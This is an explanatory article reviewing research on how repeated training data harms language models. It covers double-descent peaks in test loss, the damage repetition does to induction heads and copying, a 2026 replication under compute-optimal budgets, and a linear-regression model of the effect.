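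At $f = 50\%$, the test loss of the worst-affected models had a long plateau instead of a bump. Hernandez and colleagues regard this as a weaker form of double descent. It doesn't meet a strict definition, because the test loss stops improving for a while but never clearly rises.

They also think the peak across runs comes from what happens within each run. Suppose a model goes through a bad period while it is memorizing its pool. A run with 10,000 repeats has gone over its pool 100 times when training is only 1% complete, so it has plenty of time to recover. A run with five repeats may end before the bad period begins. At some repeat count in between, a run will end during the bad period, and the final losses will peak there.

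This can't be the whole explanation, because the pools also differ in size. At $f = 10\%$, the run with 10,000 repeats has only 1 million tokens to memorize, while the run with 100 repeats has 100 million. The bad period could therefore be shallower in the first run as well as earlier. The published learning curves are for fractions of 90% and 50%, so the evidence for the best-known result, at 10%, is the comparison between finished models.

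### The band of harmful repeat counts

To predict which repeat counts do serious damage, Hernandez and colleagues looked for the points on either side of each peak where the damage was half its maximum on a logarithmic scale. For example, if effective size falls by a factor of 4 at the peak, these are the points where it falls by a factor of 2. They averaged the results over repeated fractions of 3%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 90%, and fitted each edge with a power law,

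$$E = kN^{\alpha},$$

where $E$ is the repeat count and $N$ the number of parameters. The lower edge has $k = 4.2 \times 10^6$ and $\alpha = -0.56$, and the upper edge has $k = 5.1 \times 10^7$ and $\alpha = -0.50$.

For a model with 800 million parameters, $N^{0.56}$ is about 96,800, so the lower edge is at $4.2 \times 10^6 / 96{,}800 \approx 43$ repeats. The square root of $N$ is about 28,300, so the upper edge is at about 1,800 repeats. The table gives the band for other sizes too, and the number of tokens per parameter in a 100-billion-token run.

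| Parameters | Lower edge (repeats) | Upper edge (repeats) | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 505 | 16,100 | 10,000 |
| 100 million | 139 | 5,100 | 1,000 |
| 800 million | 43 | 1,800 | 125 |
| 200 billion | 2 | 114 | 0.5 |

Hernandez and colleagues used the last row to predict that repeating data just twice would significantly harm a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. They warned developers of large models such as GPT-3 and Gopher to be careful about overfitting Wikipedia and books, which developers often repeat on purpose because the quality is high.

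The forecast holds only for training on 100 billion tokens. A compute-optimal run for a 200-billion-parameter model would use about 4 trillion, 40 times as many. If a tenth of the training tokens come from text that appears twice, the model would have 200 billion tokens of repeated text to memorize instead of 5 billion, still in only two passes.

At 100 billion tokens, models with more than about 83 billion parameters are below the break-even point of 1.2 tokens per parameter. The model in the shorter run could therefore, in principle, store all of its training text, while the models that Hernandez and colleagues trained could store only a small part of theirs. There's little reason to expect the power law behind the fitted lines to hold for both.

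The team lists the fixed token budget as its most important limitation and explains that it trained the models before Hoffmann and colleagues published the compute-optimal ratio. It also expects the damage in practice to be milder than the forecast, since large models usually train for longer and training past the peak helps. That reasoning works if longer training means more passes over the same pool. But if the repeat count stays at two, longer training means a bigger pool, and the effect on the peak isn't obvious.

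Even at 100 billion tokens, the edges of the band are approximate. Each underlying curve had only six points, so the true peak could easily fall between two of them, and a clean trend appeared only after averaging over the repeated fractions. That averaging also hides large differences in pool size. At 100 repeats, the pool has 30 million tokens when $f = 3\%$ and 900 million when $f = 90\%$. Hernandez and colleagues don't claim to have located the edges precisely, and say that different regularization could move them. They didn't investigate early stopping, dropout or weight decay.

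Within months, *Galactica* (2022), which introduced a family of language models for science, reported results from much larger models trained for four epochs. The validation loss (the loss on held-out text during training) kept falling for every model size, and the largest model, with 120 billion parameters, began to overfit only at the start of a fifth epoch. Performance on practical tasks also improved. The Galactica team called this unexpected in light of the 2022 study. According to the fitted band, the harmful range for a model with 120 billion parameters starts at about 2.6 repeats.

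The two results can be reconciled because they rest on different comparisons. Hernandez and colleagues measured damage against a model trained on unique text, and a loss that keeps falling on repeated text may still be higher than it would have been with fresh text. Galactica's four epochs show only that repeating text was better than stopping. In the Galactica models with 30 billion and 120 billion parameters, the validation loss also levelled off or rose for a while before falling again, which the Galactica team described as epoch-wise double descent.

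### The Python runs

Hernandez and colleagues repeated the experiment with models trained on Python code. Again, a certain range of repeat counts did the most damage, and that range depended on model size. Their fits for both code and ordinary text put a second epoch within the harmful range for a model with about 200 billion parameters.

However, the Python fit was noisier, and its two edges were no longer parallel. It averaged over only two repeated fractions instead of five. The collection also had only about 45 billion tokens of Python, and the models trained on them about 2.2 times, so even the supposedly unique part of the data was repeated. Code probably contains more accidental duplicates too, because programmers paste in examples and copy whole projects. The Python runs are reasonable evidence that the peak isn't specific to prose, but they add little support to the forecast for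 large models.

The team also used Python to test whether the damage lasts. They took models trained on 90% repeated text at the worst repeat count and fine-tuned them on unique Python code. The models soon forgot the repeated text, and most of the damage disappeared. The reduction in effective size fell from a factor of 73 to a factor of 1.6, now measured against a model trained on Python from scratch. The pretrained models were therefore still worse at Python than if they had started from scratch.

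### Why memorizing can pay

Why would a tenth of the training text do so much damage? Hernandez and colleagues offer an informal argument about the incentives that training creates. Their 800-million-parameter model has a loss of about 2.0 nats per token if it treats the repeated text like any other. Suppose instead that it memorizes the repeated tenth perfectly, bringing the loss there to zero, but as a result performs like a 400-million-parameter model on everything else. Its average training loss is then

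$$0.9 \times 2.2 + 0.1 \times 0 = 1.98,$$

which is slightly below 2.0. Training lowers the average loss, so it favours the second outcome, even though the loss on new text has risen from 2.0 to 2.2.

The margin is small, but it depends strongly on the repeated fraction $f$. If the loss without memorizing is $L$, memorizing lowers the average loss as long as the loss on fresh text rises by less than $fL/(1-f)$. The table compares this limit, for $L = 2.0$, with the largest rise that Hernandez and colleagues measured.

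| Repeated fraction | Largest rise that still pays (nats) | Measured reduction in effective size |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.06 | at most 1.15 times |
| 10% | 0.22 | about 2 times |
| 50% | 2.0 | 10 times (800 million parameters) |
| 90% | 18 | 73 times |

At 0.2 nats for each halving of effective size, the limits for 3% and 10% correspond to reductions in effective size by factors of about 1.2 and 2.2, close to the measured damage. The loss figures are rough, so the agreement may be partly luck. At 50% and 90%, the limit is too high to constrain much. Guessing uniformly among the 50,304 tokens in the vocabulary gives a loss of only 10.8 nats, so at 90% memorizing would lower the average training loss even if the model had learned nothing about fresh text.

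The argument doesn't explain why the damage peaks at a particular repeat count. For a fixed repeated fraction, the arithmetic is the same whether the pool repeats twice or 10,000 times. Hernandez and colleagues therefore add that the damage is large only if the model can memorize the pool and has to use much of its capacity to do so. If 5% of the data appears twice, there may be too much text and too few passes for the model to memorize it. If 0.01% appears 1,000 times, the model can memorize it using little capacity. The damage should be worst between these extremes.

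Later capacity measurements make the second idea harder to accept in its simple form. At 2.0 nats (about 2.9 bits) per token, a pool of 100 million tokens contains about 290 million bits. By Morris and colleagues' estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter, the 800-million-parameter model could store about 2.9 billion bits, so the pool should have taken up only about a tenth of its capacity. Losing a tenth of its parameters would leave the model with 720 million, but it performed nearly as badly as a model with 340 million.

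A lower capacity estimate would narrow the gap. At 0.78 bits per parameter, the figure from the random-label experiments, the pool would take up 46% of the model's capacity. A hundred passes may also be too few for the model to store text efficiently, since Morris and colleagues trained some of their models for several hundred.

The slope of the band also doesn't fit the idea that the peak always comes when the pool fills the same share of a model's capacity. The fitted exponents are close to $-0.5$, so with the total number of tokens and the repeated fraction fixed, a model with 100 times as many parameters reaches the edges of the band with a pool only about ten times larger. If the share were constant, the pool would be 100 times larger and the worst repeat count 100 times lower, giving an exponent of $-1$. Perhaps larger models also need fewer passes to memorize each document, but then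 the lower edge would depend on the speed of memorization as well as capacity.

The incentive argument also doesn't explain why the test loss falls again within a run. One possible reason is that once the loss on the pool is near zero, its tokens contribute almost nothing to the gradient. The fresh text then determines most of each update, even if it makes up only a tenth of the batch, and the model can recover some of what it lost. The 2022 experiments don't test this directly.

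Repeating a random part of the data can even help on other kinds of task. *Emergent properties with repeated examples* (2024) describes transformers trained on synthetic mathematics problems, such as finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. With a fixed amount of training, models that went over a smaller dataset 30 times did much better than models that made one to four passes over a larger one. On multiplication modulo 67, the models trained on the larger dataset learned nothing. Splitting the data into two random subsets and training more often on one of them also greatly improved performance, although this arrangement is nearly the same as a repeated pool in a language model.

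In these problems, unlike in web text, a single rule determines every answer, so a model can reach zero loss on the repeated examples by learning the rule. Most of the loss on web text comes from details that no general rule predicts, and a model can only bring that loss to zero by storing them. But this difference doesn't explain why storing them harms the model so much more than losing the space they take up would. Memorizing might interfere with some abilities much more than with others, and in the 2022 models, the ability to copy text from earlier in the input worsened far more than the overall test loss.

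## What the repeated text damages inside the model

Copying is one of the few abilities that researchers can trace to specific parts of a transformer. Attention heads do the copying because only they move information from one position in the text to another. Hernandez and colleagues could therefore test both how well their models copied and whether the heads responsible still worked.

### How attention heads copy

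A transformer keeps a vector for each position in its input, and every layer adds something to those vectors. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues explain in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), an attention head has two separable jobs: choosing positions to read from, and copying information from them. If $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$, the head adds

$$\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

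to the vector at position $i$. The attention weights $A_{ij}$ sum to 1 and depend on how well position $i$ matches position $j$. The matrix $W_{OV}$ determines how the copied information affects the prediction.

In a model with only one layer of attention, $x_j$ contains little more than the token at position $j$. A head can therefore link only three tokens: an earlier one, the current one and the next one. Elhage and colleagues call this pattern a skip-trigram. Suppose the vocabulary splits "Potters" into "Pot" and "ters". When "Pot" comes up again, a head can attend to the earlier "ters" and raise the probability that "ters" comes next. It does this because "ters" often followed "Pot" in training, and it can't detect whether "ters" followed "Pot" earlier in this text.

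Skip-trigrams also cause characteristic mistakes. A head that raises the probability of both "in mind" and "at bay" after an earlier "keep" must also raise the probability of "in bay" and "at mind". Even so, about 10 of the 12 heads in the one-layer model that Elhage and colleagues examined did a significant amount of copying.

A model with two layers can form an induction head, which copies by a general rule. Suppose the text contains "Dursley", split into "D", "urs" and "ley", and the current token is a second "D".

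1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and adds a record of the token there. The position of the first "urs" now carries the information that "D" came before it.
2. In the second layer, the induction head compares the current token with these records. It attends to the first "urs", because the record there matches "D".
3. The head copies "urs" into the prediction, which raises its probability as the next token.

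The same steps produce "ley". The rule works for any pair of tokens, including random pairs that never occurred in training. The rule needs two layers because the first has to write the records before the second can match them.

Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research tested this account on similar two-layer models, in a comment published with the paper *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022). Replacing the previous-token head's attention with an exact "look one back" pattern avoided 99% of the increase in loss that removing the head would cause. For the second head, a simple version of the induction rule avoided about 65% of the increase, and letting the rule also match two preceding tokens avoided another 10%.

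Olsson and colleagues argue that induction heads may account for most in-context learning, which they measure by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. Their evidence is causal for small attention-only models, where removing the heads greatly reduces in-context learning, but mainly correlational for large ones.

### Copying a paragraph

Hernandez and colleagues tested copying with the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, repeated 11 times in the input. A model that copies well should predict the later copies easily. When repeated text made up 3% of the training data, at the most damaging number of repeats, several model sizes copied only as well as control models with a third of their parameters. Measured by general test loss, the reduction in effective model size was at most a factor of 1.15. Repetition harmed copying more than test loss at every repeated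 fraction.

The two factors aren't perfectly comparable. The team fitted a power law to the controls' test losses but had to interpolate between the controls' copying losses. If copying loss changes little with model size, even a small rise in it will look like a large reduction in parameters.

A second result avoids this problem. In most of the two-layer models trained with $f = 50\%$, the loss fell with each further copy of the paragraph. At the worst repeat count, the loss was much higher and didn't fall at all, even over ten copies. The same happened when the team cut the paragraph from 1,463 characters to 125, so the length of the input wasn't the cause. The model also benefited less from earlier context on ordinary test text, though the drop was smaller.

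Hernandez and colleagues tested attention-only models, trained with and without repeated data, on one copy of the paragraph, in which the family names recur. They compared the probabilities the models assigned to individual tokens.

| Layers | Token to predict | Unique data | Repeated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "ters" in the last three uses of "Potters" | above 97% | below 4% |
| 2 | "ley" in the second "Dursley" | 92% | 10% |
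| 2 | "leys" in the second "Dursleys" | 44% | 4.9% |
| 2 | "ley" in "unDursleyish" | 68% | 0.4% |

For "Potters", the loss on one token rises from at most 0.03 nats to at least 3.2. These are selected examples, and the two-layer model trained on repeats did slightly better on a few other names. Some models may also have seen the passage during training, since it is famous and the training data included books and web pages.

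### The prefix-matching score

Random text removes that doubt. To test for induction heads, researchers take a sequence of $n$ random tokens, repeat it once, and measure whether a head attends to the right place during the second half. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, write the score as

$$\text{PS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} A_{i,\,i-n+1}.$$

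With $n = 50$, for example, the token at position 60 first appeared at position 10, so an induction head should attend to position 11. A head that always puts all its attention on the correct position scores 1.

Hernandez and colleagues also converted these scores into effective model sizes, but they report two different results for the damage at $f = 3\%$. Their summary gives an average reduction of 32%, which matches the factor of 1.47 in a figure caption, since $1/1.47 = 0.68$. The main text gives a factor of 2 without explaining the difference. The factor of 2 may describe a particular model size, but 1.47 is the better figure to use because it is explicitly an average and appears in two forms. It is well above the factor of 1.15 for test loss, but far below the factor of 3 for copying.

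Prefix matching suffered disproportionately only at low repeated fractions, up to about 20%, with one exception. At $f = 50\%$, a model with 1.5 million parameters matched prefixes only as well as one with 2,000, while its test loss equaled that of a model with 30,000. The same model's ability to copy paragraphs broke down completely. Both effective sizes are extrapolations, since even a one-layer model would have about 197,000 parameters by the formula for the team's standard models.

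The score also measures only where an induction head attends, and a head can attend to the right token without raising that token's probability. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports that a probe based on prefix matching alone was worse at identifying the training examples that promote induction heads than one that also covered the head's output.

### Python and fine-tuning

Repeated data also hurt performance on text unlike most of the training data. When Hernandez and colleagues tested their text-trained models on Python code, they found a small extra drop at high repeated fractions, with size multipliers of 0.84 at 50% and 0.75 at 90%. These presumably apply on top of the reduction in effective model size measured by test loss, which was already 10 times and 73 times at its worst. Otherwise the models would have done far better on Python than on ordinary text, and the team describes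 the opposite. Prefix matching showed almost the reverse pattern, with disproportionate damage at low fractions, so broken induction heads are unlikely to explain both.

Fine-tuning on unique Python code repaired most of the harm, as the previous section described, but the paper is inconsistent about the starting point. The 73-fold reduction at $f = 90\%$ comes from the discussion section and agrees with the caption of the fine-tuning graph. The results section instead gives a 10-fold reduction for an 800-million-parameter model trained with $f = 50\%$. Both versions give a 1.6-fold reduction after fine-tuning.

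For the first several billion tokens of fine-tuning, the model pretrained on repeats did much worse than one pretrained on unique text, but it then roughly caught up. Hernandez and colleagues use the term "ossification" for pretraining that leaves a model worse off than training from scratch, and they suggest that repetition may explain some earlier cases. But they needed an extreme mixture to produce a large effect. They also compared the fine-tuned models by loss alone, so it is unclear whether the induction heads recovered or the model improved in other ways.

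### Are damaged induction heads the cause?

Copying and prefix matching got worse together, as we would expect if memorization damages induction heads and the damaged heads then copy badly. Hernandez and colleagues count this as further evidence that induction heads drive in-context learning. But a wider disruption could have caused both declines.

The team looked for what had gone wrong in a two-layer model with logit attribution, which measures how much each head directly adds to the score of a predicted token. The induction head might have become weaker, or other heads might have outweighed it. The team found faint signs of both but clear evidence for neither, though other heads did look more active in the model trained on repeats.

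The team also suggests that a skip-trigram head may have entirely replaced the induction head in the two-layer model that stopped copying. This would fit Elhage and colleagues' earlier observation that the two kinds of head seem to compete for space in small models. However, the logit-attribution analysis found an apparent induction head in both the damaged model and its control, so complete replacement can't be the general explanation.

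One-layer models give a stronger reason for doubt, because they can't form this kind of induction head. Repeats still badly damaged their copying of names, so memorization must be able to disrupt copying in other ways. Their test loss also showed double descent. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* shows a similar loss peak in linear regression, which has no attention heads. A peak can therefore occur without damage to heads, although such damage may make it worse in a language model.

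Work on other models also shows that the link between induction heads and copying isn't one-to-one. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) found that removing the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores harmed in-context learning much more than removing random heads. This is evidence that those heads play a causal role in a trained model. But *Mechanistic Data Attribution* describes a 160-million-parameter model in which some heads weakened while others strengthened to compensate. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) notes that models also contain heads that suppress copying, so copying could fail even if every induction head were intact.

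A model can also copy better with fewer induction heads. The 1.7-billion-parameter models in *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) have a built-in component for copying. On a test sequence of 128 tokens, they had 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models, yet they copied random sequences better.

Timing might help separate cause from effect. In Olsson and colleagues' models, induction heads formed and in-context learning jumped between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. If the same happened in the repeated-data runs, a model trained on 100 repeats would have seen the repeated data only about five times by the end of that period. The heads would probably have formed before the model memorized much, so any damage from memorization would have come later. At 10,000 repeats, the model would have seen the repeated data about 250 times before the heads even began to form.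 Prefix-matching scores taken throughout training could test this, but the published scores compare finished models.

### Later experiments on repetition

Experiments from 2025 suggest that some kinds of repetition help induction heads form. Aoyama and colleagues trained two-layer models with 50 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text and varied how many passages contained a repeated pair of tokens. More repetition within passages led to higher prefix-matching scores. At the lowest level they tried, with repeats in 30% of passages, induction heads didn't form.

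This is different from showing the model the same document many times. A repeated document contains as many repeated pairs as it did when it was new, so the model has the same opportunities to learn copying from it. But once the model has memorized the document, copying no longer improves its predictions there. At $f = 3\%$, that would remove at most about 3% of the training signal for copying, which seems too little to make a model copy only as well as one a third of its size. Interference from memorization is a more plausible explanation than the loss of training signal.

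Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) studied repetition both within and across examples in *The emergence of sparse attention*. They trained transformers to read a list of key-value pairs followed by one of the keys and produce that key's value, a task that an induction head can solve. Repeating the relevant key within the list made the ability appear up to four times sooner. When two particular keys came up more often across the training data, the ability appeared up to twice as soon, even on test examples without repetition.

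Their explanation is that a new model spreads its attention evenly, so the one useful token has little influence and learning starts slowly. Frequent tokens are quicker to learn, and even a little progress on them teaches the model where to attend, which then helps with the rest. In their simplified mathematical model, repeating one token with probability $p$ shortens the initial plateau by a factor of about

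$$\sqrt{p^2 d + (1-p)^2},$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions in each token's vector. For $d = 64$ and $p = 0.25$, that is about 2.1.

Too much repetition had the opposite effect on new examples. If the key usually appears several times in the list, a model can do well by choosing the most frequent value, without matching the key. Training loss still fell faster with more repetition, but the resulting strategy failed on lists without repeats. In some runs with heavy repetition, test accuracy began to rise again late in training. Zucchet and colleagues attribute this to the few examples without repetition that remained in the training data. Fresh text might similarly help a language model recover from its repeated data, although their task repeats individual tokens, not whole documents.

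## The repetition peak measured again in 2026 under compute-optimal budgets

All the 2022 models trained on 100 billion tokens, regardless of size. In 2026, *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, by Jessica Chudnovsky and colleagues, repeated the experiment with token budgets that grow with model size and found the peak again. The title overstates the effect, since the largest increase in test loss was 4.2%.

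### The design

The team trained transformers of six sizes (34, 48, 63, 93, 153 and 344 million parameters), built like the open-weight Qwen3 models, on the deduplicated educational subset of FineWeb. The standard budget was 20 tokens per parameter. The four smallest models also trained at a quarter, half, twice and four times that budget. To save compute, the team stopped at twice the standard budget for the 153-million-parameter model and used only the standard budget for the largest. The team ran a separate sweep of repeat counts for each of the 25 combinations of size and budget.

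In every run with repeats, about 10% of the tokens came from the repeated pool. The largest model trained on 6.88 billion tokens, so about 688 million of them were repeats. The pool held 68.8 million tokens at 10 repeats and 688,000 at 1,000 repeats. The highest repeat count in the study was 20,000, which would leave a pool of 3,400 tokens for the smallest model on the standard budget, or about two web pages at the maximum length of 2,048 tokens.

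The team drew the repeated and fresh documents at random from the same collection and scattered the copies throughout training. It then measured the loss of each finished model on the same 150 million held-out tokens.

### A low, broad peak that moves with model size

In every sweep, the test loss was highest at an intermediate repeat count, where it was 1.0% to 4.2% (median 3.1%) above the loss of a model trained without repeats. The loss then fell as the repeat count rose further. The peak was 0.7% to 2.7% (median 1.8%) above the loss at the highest repeat count, so in a typical sweep roughly two-fifths of the increase remained there.

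Because the peaks are broad and the repeat counts widely spaced, the highest measured point is a poor guide to the true peak. Chudnovsky and colleagues therefore fitted a bell curve to each sweep,

$$\frac{L(R)-L_{\text{base}}}{L_{\text{base}}} = A\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\log_{10}R-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad R_{\text{peak}} = 10^{\mu},$$

where $L_{\text{base}}$ is the loss without repeats. The 34-million-parameter model peaked at about 1,400 repeats of 50,000 tokens, and the 344-million-parameter model at about 155 repeats of 4.5 million tokens. Over all the sweeps, the peak followed

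$$R_{\text{peak}} = 2.31\times 10^{10}\, N^{-0.96},$$

so a model with ten times the parameters does worst at about a ninth as many repeats.

For models of the same size, the harm from repetition peaked at about the same repeat count even when token budgets differed by a factor of 16. Repeated data made up a tenth of each budget, and the size of the repeated pool is that tenth divided by the repeat count. The most harmful pool must therefore have been about 16 times larger in the longest runs than in the shortest.

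The 2022 results fit this pattern. Hernandez and colleagues fitted a band of about 70 to 2,750 repeats for a model with 344 million parameters, and about 250 to 8,700 for one with 34 million. Both new peaks fall inside these bands. But at 155 repeats, the 2022 design would have had a pool of 65 million tokens, about 15 times larger than the new one, so the number of passes over the pool seems to matter more than its size.

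Each setting in the new study is a single run, so the results don't show how much the loss would change with another random seed, which is a concern when a peak can be as low as 1%. The agreement between sweeps is reassuring, but the law's upper end depends on one sweep at 344 million parameters.

### Where the law breaks

The table applies the law to larger models at 20 tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | Predicted worst repeat count | Distinct tokens in the pool |
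|---|---|---|
| 34 million | 1,360 | 50,000 |
| 344 million | 147 | 4.7 million |
| 1 billion | 53 | 38 million |
| 8 billion | 7 | 2.2 billion |
| 30 billion | 2 | 30 billion |
| 70 billion | 0.9 | 156 billion |

The last row is impossible because a document cannot appear 0.9 times. A tenth of the training budget for a 70-billion-parameter model is only 140 billion tokens. The predicted count drops below one at about 62 billion parameters.

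The prediction for 8 billion parameters could be right, and it would matter because developers repeat good sources several times. But it depends heavily on how parameters are counted. Chudnovsky and colleagues include the vocabulary tables, which contain most of the parameters in their small models. Without those tables, the smallest model has 4.9 million parameters and the largest has 169 million, so the largest is 34 times the size of the smallest instead of 10 times. A line through the same two peaks then has an exponent of about $-0.62$, much closer to the 2022 exponents of $-0.56$ and $-0.50$, which were also calculated without the vocabulary table. On this line, the worst number of repetitions is about 14 for 8 billion parameters and doesn't fall below one until about 560 billion.

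The team also fitted the peak against compute, as $R_{\text{peak}} = 1.47\times10^{7}\,C^{-0.25}$. For a compute-optimal model with 8 billion parameters, this gives about 50 repeats. The compute law is the less trustworthy of the two because longer training raises compute without moving the peak. For a model with 34 million parameters trained on the standard budget, it gives about 760 repeats, but the measured peak was at 1,400.

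For very large models, Chudnovsky and colleagues suggest reading the law only as a sign that memorization capacity grows faster than compute. Their fit doesn't support this, because the most harmful pool grows as $C^{0.93}$, slightly slower than compute. The pool does grow faster than the number of training tokens, which is why the law stops holding. The version of the abstract on the ICML conference site leaves out the claim about compute.

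Two other experiments from 2026 tested how often to repeat a valuable source, and their results differ on what happens as models grow. Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, mixed a fixed pool of 100 million tokens with general web text, drawing 80% of training tokens from the pool. For a pool of medical papers, the best of the seven repeat counts they tried at both sizes fell from 12 at 200 million parameters to 8 at 520 million. Reusing the best count from an 80-million-parameter model would have raised the larger model's loss by 0.85 nats on the medical papers and 2.49 on a collection of court cases.

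Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, instead fixed the number of tokens per parameter at more than 100 and made the pool grow with the model. They repeated code, mathematics, Wikipedia and medical text one to seven times, and found that the best repeat count rose slightly with model size. When they kept the amount of training data fixed, the best count fell as models grew. A repeat count that works for a small model may therefore be too high for a larger one if the pool stays the same size.

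Neither experiment tests the peak law directly. Both measure loss on new text from the repeated source, so that source is especially useful for the model to learn, and both look for the best repeat count rather than the worst. Chudnovsky and colleagues, by contrast, repeat a random sample that is no more useful than the rest of the training text.

### Compute-equivalent loss

A 3% rise in test loss can matter because it can take a lot of compute to lower the loss by that much. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, introduced a way to express improvements in terms of compute. For each technique that improves a finished model, such as giving it a web browser or a calculator, they asked by what factor training compute would have to increase to produce the same improvement. They called this factor the compute-equivalent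 gain. A gain of 5 means that the technique improves performance on that task as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would.

Chudnovsky and colleagues applied the same idea to damage. If $C^{*}$ is the compute that a run without repeats would need to reach the same loss, and $C$ is the compute actually spent, then

$$\text{compute-equivalent loss} = 1 - \frac{C^{*}}{C}.$$

To find $C^{*}$, the team fitted a curve to the six models trained without repeats on the standard budget:

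$$L(C) = 2.365 + 6.647\times10^{5}\, C^{-0.317}.$$

The first number is the floor, the loss that remains however much compute goes into training. The largest model used $6 \times 344\text{ million} \times 6.88\text{ billion} \approx 1.42\times10^{19}$ operations. For a run of that size without repeats, the curve gives a loss 0.564 nats above the floor. At the worst repeat count, the model finished about 0.65 nats above it. Solving the curve for compute gives

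$$\frac{C^{*}}{C} = \left(\frac{0.564}{0.65}\right)^{1/0.317} \approx 0.64.$$

The team reports 0.67, which is within rounding of this, so the run wasted about a third of its compute.

Leaving out the repeated documents would have been better. The run would have been 10% shorter, and near the compute-optimal point its loss would have matched that of a run with about 10% less compute. At the peak, including the repeats wasted more than three times that much compute.

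The next table gives the compute-equivalent loss for every model size on the standard budget. The second and last columns come from the fitted curve.

| Parameters | Loss without repeats (nats) | Compute-equivalent loss at the peak | Implied rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 million | 4.81 | 19% | 0.17 |
| 48 million | 4.33 | 19% | 0.14 |
| 63 million | 4.02 | 21% | 0.13 |
| 93 million | 3.66 | 21% | 0.10 |
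| 153 million | 3.31 | 26% | 0.09 |
| 344 million | 2.93 | 33% | 0.08 |

As models get larger, repetition wastes a larger share of compute but raises the loss by less. The loss curve flattens, so larger models need more compute to lower the loss by a hundredth of a nat. The damage therefore grows with scale if measured by wasted compute, which is what matters to someone paying for the training run, and shrinks if measured by loss.

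#### How far to trust the third

Because the curve has three parameters fitted to only six runs, Chudnovsky and colleagues treat their compute-equivalent losses as point estimates and regard the existence of the peak as the firmer result. The curve matches the six runs to within about 0.015 nats. If the true loss of the largest unrepeated model were 0.015 nats above or below the curve, the compute-equivalent loss would be 27% or 39%, respectively.

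On the paper's own curve, the 34-million-parameter model is about 2.4 nats above the floor and the largest model only 0.56, so an error in the floor matters most for the headline figure. This contradicts the paper's claim that estimates for the smaller models are less certain because those models are closer to the floor.

Much larger experiments have also left this kind of curve uncertain. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refitted the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues to 240 runs. The estimate of the floor had a standard error of 0.03 nats, and one coefficient had a standard error of more than 60%, though the new fit did support the usual 20 tokens per parameter. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) found that curves can match the measured runs almost equally well and still diverge at larger scales. In its synthetic example, two curves within 1% of the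 best possible fit differed by a factor of 74.6 in the compute needed to reach a given loss, at 300 times the compute of the largest run.

That is a strong reason not to use the six-point curve for an 8-billion-parameter model. It matters less for the calculation above, because 67% of the largest model's compute lies between the compute used for the two largest models. A straight line between those two points, with compute on a logarithmic scale, doesn't need the floor and gives a compute-equivalent loss of about 28%. So "between a quarter and two-fifths" is a fair summary for this model.

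#### Compared with the 2022 damage

Hernandez and colleagues measured the damage as a reduction in effective model size, and their 800-million-parameter model lost more than half. Near the compute-optimal point, removing a third of the parameters hurts performance about as much as removing a third of the compute. The 344-million-parameter model in the new study therefore had an effective size of roughly 230 million parameters on the same number of tokens.

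Repetition did more damage in the 2022 experiments, even to smaller models. At 1,220 repeats, models with 10 to 100 million parameters lost nearly half of their effective size. But those models also trained for far longer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of repetition. The learning rate might also explain some of the difference. Chudnovsky and colleagues calculated it from a formula and didn't tune it for each model size, and a lower rate could slow memorization. Neither group tested this by varying the learning rate.

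### A peak from duplicates in linear regression

Chudnovsky and colleagues use linear regression to show how duplicated examples alone can produce a peak. Each example has many random input features, and the target depends on all of them, but the model receives only the first $m$. The model can't predict the effect of the hidden features on the target, so this effect, called the example's error, acts like noise with variance $s^2$. The training set contains $n$ examples that appear once and $d$ examples that appear $r$ times each.

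All $r$ copies of an example have the same error. With $r$ different examples, the errors would partly cancel, and the variance of their sum would be $r s^2$. With $r$ copies, the errors add up to $r$ times one error, with variance $r^2 s^2$. In the fit itself, however, $r$ copies count only as $r$ rows. Let $C_u$ and $C_d$ be the matrices of summed products of the visible features, for the unique and the repeated examples. The fit then depends on $G = C_u + rC_d$, and the spread of the errors on $V = C_u + r^2C_d$. The expected test error beyond $s^2$ is

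$$s^2\,\mathrm{tr}\,(G^{-2}V),$$

where the trace, tr, adds up the error over all directions of the visible features.

A rough approximation, which isn't in the paper, shows where the peak comes from. Suppose that there are many more unique examples than visible features, and that the repeated examples are few and nearly at right angles to each other. Along the direction of one repeated example, the unique examples contribute about $n$ to $G$. Each copy contributes about $m$, because a vector of $m$ random features has a squared length of about $m$. This direction adds roughly

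$$s^2\,\frac{n + r^2 m}{(n + rm)^2}$$

to the test error, compared with $s^2/n$ if the example were absent.

The extra error from a single repeated example never falls as the repeats increase. It levels off near $s^2/m$, when the model fits the example exactly. The total extra error has a peak only because the experiment fixes the number of repeated rows, so doubling the repeats halves the number of distinct repeated examples. For large $r$, multiplying the extra error per example by $1/r$ gives a total proportional to $rm/(n+rm)^2$, which is largest when $rm = n$.

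The table gives an example with $m = 100$ visible features, 9,000 unique examples and 1,000 repeated rows. It shows the extra error compared with training on the unique examples alone, as a percentage of $s^2$.

| Repeats | Distinct repeated examples | Extra error per example | Total extra error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 0.03% | 1.5% |
| 50 | 20 | 0.12% | 2.4% |
| 100 | 10 | 0.27% | 2.7% |
| 200 | 5 | 0.47% | 2.3% |
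| 500 | 2 | 0.71% | 1.4% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.83% | 0.8% |

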